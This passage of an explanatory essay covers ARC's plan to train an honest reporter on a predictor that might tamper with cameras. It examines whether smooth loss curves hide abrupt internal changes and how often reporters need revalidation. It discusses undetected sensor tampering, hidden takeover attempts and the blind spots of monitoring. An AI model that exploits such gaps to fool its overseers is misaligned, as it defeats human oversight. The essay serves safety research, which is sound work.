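He also thinks a failure here might point to a deeper problem. If no efficient method can separate the model's predictions of real safety from its predictions of successful tampering, even perfect labels for every situation would not be enough to train an honest reporter. In a sense, the model would then not know that it is tampering with the cameras, so there would be no such knowledge to elicit.

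### ARC's bet in 2026

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) later gave the idea a more exact target, which is to estimate a network's average output without relying on random samples. The output might be whether a detector classifies an action as catastrophic. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Finding one catastrophe by sampling whole cases would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, with about 3 million samples in all.

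ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that an estimator with a good explanation of the network can always do at least as well as sampling. If the estimator runs for as long as 1/ε<sup>2</sup> runs of the network would take, its average squared error should be at most ε<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε<sup>2</sup> random samples would achieve. The estimate must also be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it is deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. ARC has no formal definition of the term.

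One version of the principle, called "train and explain", continues the idea from 2022. An algorithm follows the training and builds the explanation in parallel, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. This limit applies to the whole run, so it is looser than the 2022 condition, which applied to every step. A mode that suddenly needs a large new piece of explanation would break the 2022 condition, but the newer one allows it as long as the algorithm completes the explanation within the total time limit.

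The results so far are for much simpler cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that beats random sampling, both in theory and in experiments, on wide multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. These networks are untrained, so their weights are still random and they have no learned structure to explain. ARC says the explanation can be empty in such cases. By late 2025, ARC had also made partial progress on very wide networks with one hidden layer, in which only the last layer of weights was trained. Neither result tests whether an explainer can keep up with a deep network as it learns new ways to predict.

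Developers may have to watch training, even if they would rather examine only the finished model. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, nobody could recover its structure from them afterwards. ARC plans to record each new piece of structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator as advice. Training may never scramble a network this badly, but the argument suggests that some structure could be much easier to detect while it forms. This is a reason to check frequently, whether or not honest updates are small.

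ARC doesn't yet know how to do this. According to the same piece, ARC has no complete account of how to encode structure or use it, and doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. The piece's author would take continued failure on toy examples as a "huge red flag". Real data is another problem, because the estimator still has to learn some facts from samples. For example, no analysis of a network's weights can show how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC's rough answer is that sampling is acceptable for facts about the world, because training hasn't optimised the world to look good to overseers.

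Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. The riskier bet, which he puts at less than 50-50, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. This is a more general form of the old step condition. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He still thinks it worth doing as a backup, because he sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

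In the comments, one reader called the plan a bet that P = NP, the unproven claim that whenever a solution is easy to check it is also easy to find. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but has little to do with that question. Another reader argued that a complete account of a model's computation would still not pick out the parts that matter for alignment, since the same action can be helpful or manipulative depending on facts outside the model. Asked a related question, Christiano said ARC is starting with behaviour that has an exact definition. It hopes later to identify things like the diamond as the cause of certain regularities in what people observe, but he says its explanation of how to do this is far from complete.

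That gap is close to the original problem of the hidden theft. Christiano explains that ARC's estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over. Its users would ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins. It would not rise if the takeover were so well hidden that an investigation would find nothing. He suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but calls the approach far from bulletproof.

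## Whether a smooth loss curve means smooth change inside the model

ARC's counterexample needs a predictor that takes up a new way of modelling the world more or less all at once. That may sound unlikely for a real network, since training consists of a huge number of tiny adjustments and the average loss usually falls along a smooth curve. But the chain needs more than that. Three claims are easy to run together here:

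- The weights move only a little at each training step.
- The average loss falls smoothly.
- The representation changes slowly enough for a reporter to follow it from one check to the next.

Ordinary training mostly satisfies the first two. The chain depends on the third, which doesn't follow from either of the others.

### Small weight changes and fast changes of mechanism

Suppose a network blends two internal mechanisms, A and B, and the share of B is

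*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−1000*w*</sup>),

where *w* is a single weight. The factor of 1,000 could come from three layers that each amplify a signal tenfold. At *w* = −0.005 the share of B is 0.7 percent, and at *w* = +0.005 it is 99.3 percent. One weight has moved by 0.01, and the network now works in a different way.

Everything in this example changes continuously, but a continuous change can be arbitrarily fast. Suppose the share of B follows the same S-shaped curve over training, with λ in place of the 1,000 and training steps in place of *w*. Going from 10 to 90 percent then takes about 4.4/λ steps, which is 440 steps if λ is 0.01 and fewer than five if λ is 1. Developers who check every 1,000 steps could miss the whole transition in either case.

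The plan therefore needs a bound on the *rate* of change. If the honest translator never needs more than *r* bits of updating per training step, and an update of *u* bits is safe, developers can check every *u*/*r* steps. If *u* is 500 bits, as earlier, and *r* is half a bit, they would check every 1,000 steps. Continuity alone doesn't give a value for *r*. In ARC's counterexample, no such value exists, because the reporter needs the whole second translator at once.

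### A thousand abrupt skills under one smooth curve

The average loss is a poor guide for a different reason, because it combines many separate improvements. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills over 100,000 training steps, and each skill lowers the average loss by 0.001. The model could learn the skills one at a time, each instantly, at intervals of 100 steps, or it could improve at all 1,000 together at a steady pace. The loss curve would look almost the same in both cases.

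| Training step | Loss, skills learned one at a time | Loss, all skills improving together | Mastery of skill 500, one at a time | Mastery of skill 500, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0% | 0% |
| 49,900 | 2.501 | 2.501 | 0% | 49.9% |
| 50,000 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 100% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 100% | 100% |

The two loss curves never differ by more than 0.001, which random variation in the measurements could easily hide. If skill 500 is recognising a screen in front of the camera, the first model learns it in a single step and the second learns it over the whole run. A reporter might have to track the two models very differently, but nobody could tell them apart from the loss. Abrupt learning shows up in the average loss only when one skill matters a lot or the model learns many at once. Learning fifty skills at once would cause a visible drop of 0.05.

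Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this kind of averaging. They wanted to explain *scaling laws*, the finding that average loss falls along a predictable power-law curve as developers add parameters, data or training steps. Their hypothesis is that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called *quanta*, each of which it has either learned or not. It learns the most often used quanta first, and the *k*-th is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to

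*k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>,

where α is a positive constant. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that use it, then after *n* quanta the remaining reducible loss is approximately proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>. This is a smooth power law, although every step on the way to it is a jump.

Later quanta are rarer, so learning one lowers the average loss less, which makes it harder to detect from the loss curve. With α = 0.4, the thousandth quantum lowers the average loss by about one sixteen-thousandth as much as the first. Nothing in the theory suggests that a rare quantum is easier to translate than a common one.

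Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even, and extra bits in the input indicate which subtask to do. The most common subtask comes up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, with the drops coming at different times, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

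Their evidence from language models was less clear. They measured the loss of the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, on about 10 million *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that the models read and predict). For some tokens, the loss fell sharply at one model size. For most, it fell at several sizes, which would fit the hypothesis only if each of those predictions drew on several quanta. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any gradual curve.

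In a later and much larger test, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the main run, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the loss on a typical token stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a limited stretch of training, and settled on a lower plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, and the average of the fitted curves closely matched the real validation loss. When they replaced all the individual drops with one standard shape but kept the time at which each token was learned, they could still recover how fast the overall loss fell. The smooth curve therefore comes mainly from tokens being learned at different times.

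This is good evidence that averaging happens in realistic training, though an S-shaped fit captures one main transition per token and would smooth over any smaller ones. The fit also reflects only the model's outputs. A token's loss might drop quickly because the model has built something new, or because it has started to use something it built slowly.

Other theorists doubt that the quanta arrive one by one. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from first principles, which supports part of the hypothesis, but in its model, networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. These objections matter for the chain because a reporter could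 probably follow many slow changes more easily than a series of jumps.

### Grokking, induction heads and grammar

The argument so far shows only that abrupt changes could occur inside a model while its loss curve stays smooth. Researchers have also looked inside networks during a few sudden improvements, and the internal changes they found were not always sudden.

*Grokking* is a long delay between a network memorising its training examples and getting new ones right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The network learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 13 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).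 Accuracy on the training examples soon reached 100 percent, while accuracy on new examples stayed low for a long time before rising sharply.

The finished network turns each number into angles around a circle, at a few frequencies, and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles. Angles wrap around after a full turn, which gives the remainder. Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could calculate two measures at earlier checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting every frequency except the few the finished algorithm uses, so it measures how well that algorithm works alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss after deleting only those few. Both improved continuously before the jump.

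*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists the three phases as memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. A *circuit* is a set of parts of the network that together carry out a computation. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the jump comes during cleanup, and until then noise from the memorised answers hides much of the general algorithm's benefit.

For a while, the network contains two ways of answering, as in ARC's counterexample, and the circuit for the new one grows while the test loss barely changes. A reporter that has to read both would need updating long before anyone watching the test loss saw a reason to update it. On the other hand, the new circuit grows gradually, as supporters of repeated retraining hope.

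*Induction heads* are parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that what followed it will follow again. After one mention of "Harry Potter", for example, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form in a short window, during which the models also get much better at learning from the text in front of them. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it appeared in the same way in some small models trained on different data. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the model was worse after the change at predicting tokens that broke an earlier pattern. Gains on other tokens would offset this in the average loss.

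In a controlled experiment reported in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss of small transformers dropped suddenly just as the induction circuit formed, and the models ended with 99.99 percent accuracy. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output then lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although those heads had helped lower the loss earlier in training. Another layer had taken over their role, which suggests that a reporter tuned to the first layer's contribution would have had to be retuned to that layer.

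Such a change can involve weight movement in only a few dimensions. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. They observed that only 3 of those dimensions account for the induction head.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes both a visible jump and hidden ones in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. In an ordinary run, some attention heads came to specialise in grammatical relations, and the model appeared to improve at using short and long contexts all at once. In another run, Chen and colleagues suppressed this specialisation. The model then improved in a series of breakthroughs, first with the longest contexts and later with shorter ones,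 while the validation loss looked smooth. This is an example of the averaging argument in a real network, since the breakthroughs were spread out and left no visible drop. Chen and colleagues warn that the improvements in the ordinary run might appear simultaneous only because they saved fewer checkpoints at that point in training.

### Looking for changes the loss doesn't show

People found these cases because they noticed a jump or already had a skill in mind. More recent methods search for changes without anyone specifying where to look.

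Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tracked the loss on each example separately and divided each change in loss among different directions of movement in the weights. A direction's contribution is approximately the slope of the loss along it multiplied by how far the weights moved along it, and they added a correction for curvature. They then grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

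They tried this on a model with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by which digit of the answer the model was predicting, but not by whether they required carrying a 1. Only 51 percent of the examples in the best such group involved carrying, compared with 97 percent in the best group under the new method. After step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off, 35.5 percent of the new groups had a hidden breakthrough by their definition, and none of the ordinary groups did. A model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

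The 35.5 percent figure is weaker evidence of abrupt change than it sounds. The formula dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most and counts it as hidden if that point comes late enough. The acceleration doesn't have to be large, and even a gentle curve has a point where it accelerates most. The plotted curves do show some sharp changes, and the separation of carrying from the other skills is impressive whether or not the changes are abrupt. But both models are tiny, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and heavy computation that would be hard to repeat at scale.

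Another approach studies the shape of the loss around the current weights instead of the examples. A network is more *degenerate* the more freely its weights can change without affecting its loss. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures degeneracy by how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε gets smaller. This volume shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup>, so halving ε divides it by about 2<sup>λ</sup>. A low λ means many nearby settings do equally well. Researchers estimate λ by moving the weights around near their current values and recording how much the loss rises.

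Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ through the training of a language model with 3 million parameters and used its plateaus to divide the run into stages:

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
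| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from context |

They found no significant change in the fifth and final stage. Repeating the training with other random seeds gave similar stages. They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, and they claim that degeneracy and development are linked, but not that one causes the other.

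A second, much smaller network from the same work shows that average loss can improve while performance on some inputs gets worse. The network learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its test loss kept falling as it improved on typical inputs, but it got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, many of the weights in its final layer went to zero, so its predictions depended on only a handful of dimensions.

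The loss can even stop falling while the representation keeps improving. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) trained small "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network whose output depends on only some directions in the input. Under a training rule that takes steps of fixed length, the student's loss bounced for thousands of steps without falling, and in some cases its average rose. Meanwhile, the student was either already aligned with the teacher's directions or becoming more aligned with them. This happened in all 33 set-ups tested, but the training rule is special and the networks are very different from language models.

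### Features that come and go

Reporters read activations, so the most direct evidence comes from comparing activations across checkpoints. A common tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Dictionaries fitted separately to each checkpoint number their features differently, so it's hard to tell whether a feature has survived from one checkpoint to the next. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) deals with this by fitting a continual series of autoencoders. A *crosscoder* instead learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once.

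Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, fitted crosscoders to three open models with about a billion parameters each. They estimated how much each feature helped the model to match a verb to its subject, then compared its importance at three points in training. These are some of their features for the Pythia model:

| Feature | Share of importance after 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
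|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Compound nouns, mostly in scientific writing | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The model's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 percent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, but the features behind it changed. A reporter that judged grammar from the compound-noun feature would have been relying on a useful feature at 4 billion tokens, but that feature was useless for the task by the end of training. In OLMo, another of the models, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion.

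This shows that the features a model relies on can change substantially while its accuracy stays constant. Three checkpoints are too few to tell whether the replacement was sudden or slow. The percentages measure importance for one task, so a feature at 0 percent may still exist in the model.

Some apparent changes lie in how a model *expresses* what it represents. A language model's last step is the *readout*, a table of weights that turns the final activations, called the hidden state, into a score for each possible next token. If *h* is the hidden state and *v* is the readout's row for some token, the token's score is *h* · *v*, and between two checkpoints it changes by

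Δ*h* · *v* + *h* · Δ*v* + Δ*h* · Δ*v*.

A jump in the output can therefore come from the hidden state, the readout, or both. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Learning to Read Out* by training probes on the hidden states. For prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", they tested whether a probe could tell that the subject is plural and whether the model itself preferred "are" to "is". In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probe was close to perfect by step 512, when the model's own answers were still at chance. The readout reorganised between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training.

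Dating the skill by the model's answers would have put it too late. He and colleagues also trained four small models, three of which differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between probe and output sooner, yet the final losses agreed to within 0.06. The lag mostly disappears after the early part of training, so it matters less for later checkpoints. The lag is still encouraging for reporters in general, because a simple tool could read the information in the hidden state before the model could use it.

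### Jumps that come from the metric

Some apparent jumps don't reflect any sudden change in the model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and pointed out that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the suddenness might be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that all-or-nothing scores, such as exact match, jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

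The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the model has to get every one right. If its errors are independent and its chance of getting each token right is *p*, it scores *p*<sup>10</sup>:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement per token looks like a long period of failure followed by rapid success. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) similarly reports that tasks on which fully trained large models suddenly did better than fully trained small ones improved smoothly when measured throughout a model's own training.

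The choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden gain in ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still reports discontinuities on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues object that a smoother metric may be smooth because it measures the wrong thing. They describe two models that ignore the question and get Brier scores of 1.5 and 0.75, where lower is better. On questions with four options, this would happen if one model were always certain of the first option and the other always gave each option 25 percent. The second scores better, although neither has any ability to answer the questions. Du and colleagues conclude, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities do emerge once a model's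 training loss reaches a threshold, and that continuous metrics can't remove that threshold.

Both sides are arguing about outputs, so resolving their dispute wouldn't settle what happens to representations. There is some direct evidence that representations can develop smoothly. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined how language models represent numbers, looking for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10. Both the patterns and the accuracy of probes that read them grew steadily from the start of training. The paper's proposed explanation is that a language model keeps training on new text, whereas a grokking network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. In the paper's experiments with small models trained on three-digit addition, one run grokked but another with a different random seed did not.

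A model's output can still jump when it trains on fresh data. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models that saw each training example only once gradually learned internal features that had no visible effect, then suddenly mastered the whole task. As in grokking, the internals changed slowly before the output changed quickly, which is fairly good for a reporter that reads the internals.

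### Models that share no weights

All of this concerns checkpoints from a single run, where each version inherits its weights from the one before. Developers sometimes train a new model from scratch. The new model may be only slightly more capable than the old one, but the two share no weights, so we can't infer from a small gain in ability how much their representations differ. The chain could continue across such a step only if separately trained models develop similar representations.

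The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, whatever their design or training data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes supporting results from models of both text and images, in which more capable models were more similar to each other.

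How much models converge depends on the similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. To correct for this, they randomly shuffled the pairing of inputs between two models to estimate the score chance alone would produce. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs disappeared. Two models still tended to place the same items close to a given item, but they didn't agree on how close. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that the original link between performance and similarity holds only for a measure of shared neighbours.

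*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity came from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. The convergence that did occur was mostly in the early processing of the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

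Shared neighbours might help developers match up the contents of two models, but they don't show where each fact is, which a direct translator needs. Models trained with the same recipe may be easier to match. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten random seeds at each of five model sizes and found language-model training largely stable, with some exceptions. Wang and colleagues saw the same tokens become learnable at similar times in independent runs. But two models can learn the same things in the same order and still encode them differently, so the safer way to extend a chain is to keep training the old model.

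### How much warning internal measurements give

If developers can't use the loss to predict when a representation is about to change, they might be able to use measurements from inside the model. Several of the measurements above changed before the model's behaviour did, but most of them need information that developers wouldn't have at the time.

Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted and excluded loss only because they had already worked out the finished algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, says researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen what those heads became, and they found that the heads of the future induction circuit began to work together before step 6,500,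 at least 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed.

The local learning coefficient needs no knowledge of the mechanism, but its changes mostly coincided with changes in the model. A plateau is also hard to recognise until the curve has started to leave it. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) makes a stronger claim for a ratio calculated from hidden states without any labels. The ratio compares the network's current state with a theoretical threshold at which structure should begin to form. According to Yang, it signals the start of useful structure, and also the start of a collapse, many epochs (full passes through the training data) before ordinary performance measures change. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only about once, so it isn't obvious how much notice the ratio would give their developers.

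| Measurement | How early it moved | What developers need to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on hidden states (He and colleagues) | Near-perfect by step 512, with outputs still at chance | The fact to look for, and labelled examples of it |
| Restricted and excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | During the plateau, before test performance jumped | The finished algorithm |
| Links between attention heads (Hoogland and colleagues) | At least 2,000 steps before the induction-head stage | Which heads will matter |
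| Local learning coefficient (Hoogland and colleagues) | At about the same time as the change | Nothing about the mechanism |
| Hidden-state ratio (Yang) | "Many epochs" before performance measures | No labels |

Theory can sometimes predict when a mechanism will appear inside a model, but only if researchers know which mechanism to expect. In the minimal setting that Muşat and colleagues studied, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

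Probes are the most practical of these for a developer running the chain, because the labelled questions already exist. Developers could use them to detect when the model has begun to represent a fact people know how to ask about. For a fact no human knows, like the attack through the vault's transistors, they would need an alarm that works without labels. They could then learn that something had changed, but not what the reporter now had to translate.

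## Choosing how far apart the checkpoints are

A warning signal inside the model helps only if developers check it often enough, but each check uses resources. According to the small-steps argument, checks must be close enough together that updating the honest reporter from one to the next takes fewer bits than switching to a human simulator. Nobody can measure either number of bits directly, so developers have to base the spacing on something they can measure.

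### Four ways to measure a step

Training compute is the most convenient measure, because developers know it before they start. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to its changelog, an October 2024 revision called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is roughly training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A forum summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, describes a shorter interval in OpenAI's first policy of this kind, with tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled.

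Even if developers check at every doubling, as much as half of a run's training can take place between the last two checks. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, which is exactly one doubling, so the whole stage could fit between two checks. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* raises a similar worry about Anthropic's interval. It notes that in-context learning emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and argues that something else could change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less. Equal amounts of compute can also produce very different changes in the model.

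Loss at least measures a result of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a shared measure of progress called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Its logarithm is the average loss. On OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. It also says it wasn't clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at those values.

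The proposal lists several weaknesses. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach, and near that floor, smaller improvements in loss should bring larger gains in ability. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37 percent of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5, but 58 percent if it is 0.65. Equal steps in loss therefore don't produce equal steps in ability, and they may not produce equal changes in representation either, since averaging can hide abrupt changes.

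Scores on benchmarks, or on how long a task a model can complete, measure ability more directly. They also matter to the chain because people can label fewer of a model's plans as it becomes more capable. But a score stops rising once models get nearly everything right, and a test covers only what its designers thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways the existing pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to it and built new tests. A score can also stay constant while the representation changes, as Bayazit and colleagues found with grammar.

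Spacing checkpoints by measured internal change fits the argument best, provided developers measure that change by its effect on the reporter. Raw change in the activations can overstate the size of an update, since Tsatsos's probes kept working after the direction they read had turned. Developers learn more from how far the old reporter's score falls on labelled questions and how much the reporter has to change to regain that score.

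That still covers only the labelled questions, so, like the loss and the benchmark scores, it would miss the new mode in ARC's counterexample while the mode has little weight. To notice the mode early, developers would also need to look for new structure without using labels, for instance with a crosscoder.

None of the four yardsticks measures how many bits it takes to switch to simulation, which is the other side of the comparison. Developers could make a rough estimate by training a copy of the reporter to answer as a fooled human would and recording how much the copy changes. They could train it on staged thefts, where they know both the truth and what a viewer would believe. Training might not find the smallest change that works, so the real figure could be lower.

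### What the checks cost

If one revalidation costs a fraction *r* of the training run, then *n* of them bring the total to

(1 + *nr*) × cost of the run.

At 1 percent each, 100 revalidations double the bill.

How many checks the chain needs depends on how hard it is to switch. In the table below, the translator is 50,000 bits long, as in the earlier example, and each update is 1 percent of the run. Each check delays training by three days and needs 1,000 new questions, which take a person five minutes each to label. All these figures are made up.

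| Bits needed to switch | Fewest updates | Total cost, compared with the run alone | Delay | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 1.06 times | 18 days | 500 hours |
| 2,000 | 26 | 1.26 times | 78 days | About 2,200 hours |
| 300 | 167 | 2.67 times | 501 days | About 13,900 hours |

If the switch is easy, the plan could become too slow before it becomes too expensive. Developers can avoid most of the delay by continuing to train while a check runs, but then the newest predictor has no validated reporter, and they have to discard the extra training if the check fails. Labelling is harder to speed up, because the tests need questions that weren't used to train the reporter, and people take longer to judge what a stronger predictor does.

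Checking more often can also make each check worse. Besides its compute trigger, Anthropic's policy limited how long improvements made after a model's main training could accumulate before a new check. The October 2024 revision extended this limit from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the three-month schedule led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

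ARC wants an aligned system to stay *competitive*, meaning that it should perform about as well as the system developers would otherwise have built, and cost little more. Otherwise, developers who skip the safeguard would overtake those who use it. ARC is fairly relaxed about the reporter's cost. If training the reporter costs 10 percent as much as training the predictor, doubling that cost adds only another 10 percent of the predictor's training cost. ARC is much more concerned about restrictions on how the predictor learns, since these could rule out its most efficient ways of thinking. The chain mostly leaves the predictor's training alone, but its rules say developers should stop if even small increments fail, and a developer who stops while competitors continue is no longer competitive.

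The overhead of checking may also grow with the predictor. If the translator gets longer while a switch always takes the same number of bits, a translator ten times as long needs ten times as many checks. If every check takes the same amount of work, an overhead of 100 percent would become 1,000 percent. The overhead stays limited only if smaller steps take less work to check. For example, if each check takes 10 percent as much work as the training since the last one, the total overhead is 10 percent however many checks there are. Refitting a reporter might take less work after a smaller step, but labelling a fresh set of questions probably wouldn't.

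Nobody seems to have published the cost of revalidating a reporter at this scale, though some figures exist for other safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's September pause in training as having "a real competitive cost". The company wants shared standards so that more cautious developers don't fall behind.

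### Checking coarsely and searching backwards

Developers can space their checks unevenly. They could save checkpoints often, revalidate the reporter rarely, and run a less demanding measure of internal change in between. When that measure changes sharply, or a revalidation fails, they would search the saved checkpoints for the point where the change began.

Suppose developers have saved 1,024 checkpoints since the last trusted one, and the newest shows a change. They test checkpoint 512. If it also shows the change, the change began there or earlier; otherwise, it began later. Each test halves the range, so 10 tests find the first changed checkpoint (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024). If each test takes 1 percent as much compute as the training run, this *bisection* takes 10 percent as much. Testing all 1,024 checkpoints would take more than ten times as much compute as the run. After the bisection,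 the developers can go back to the last unchanged checkpoint and update the reporter in small steps from there.

Ten tests are enough only if there is a single change and it lasts. If there are several lasting changes, searching with a test for any difference from the trusted checkpoint will find the earliest one. The developers then have to search again from that point, which takes up to 10 tests for each further change.

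The search can miss changes that reverse. Suppose a feature appears at checkpoint 100, disappears at 400 and returns for good at 900. The test at 512 finds nothing, so the search moves to later checkpoints and ends at 900, missing the first appearance. If the feature had never returned, the newest checkpoint would look normal and the search wouldn't start at all. This could easily happen in practice. In the Pythia model that Bayazit and colleagues examined, the feature for the word piece "man" lost nearly all its importance and later regained most of it, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have shown little change.

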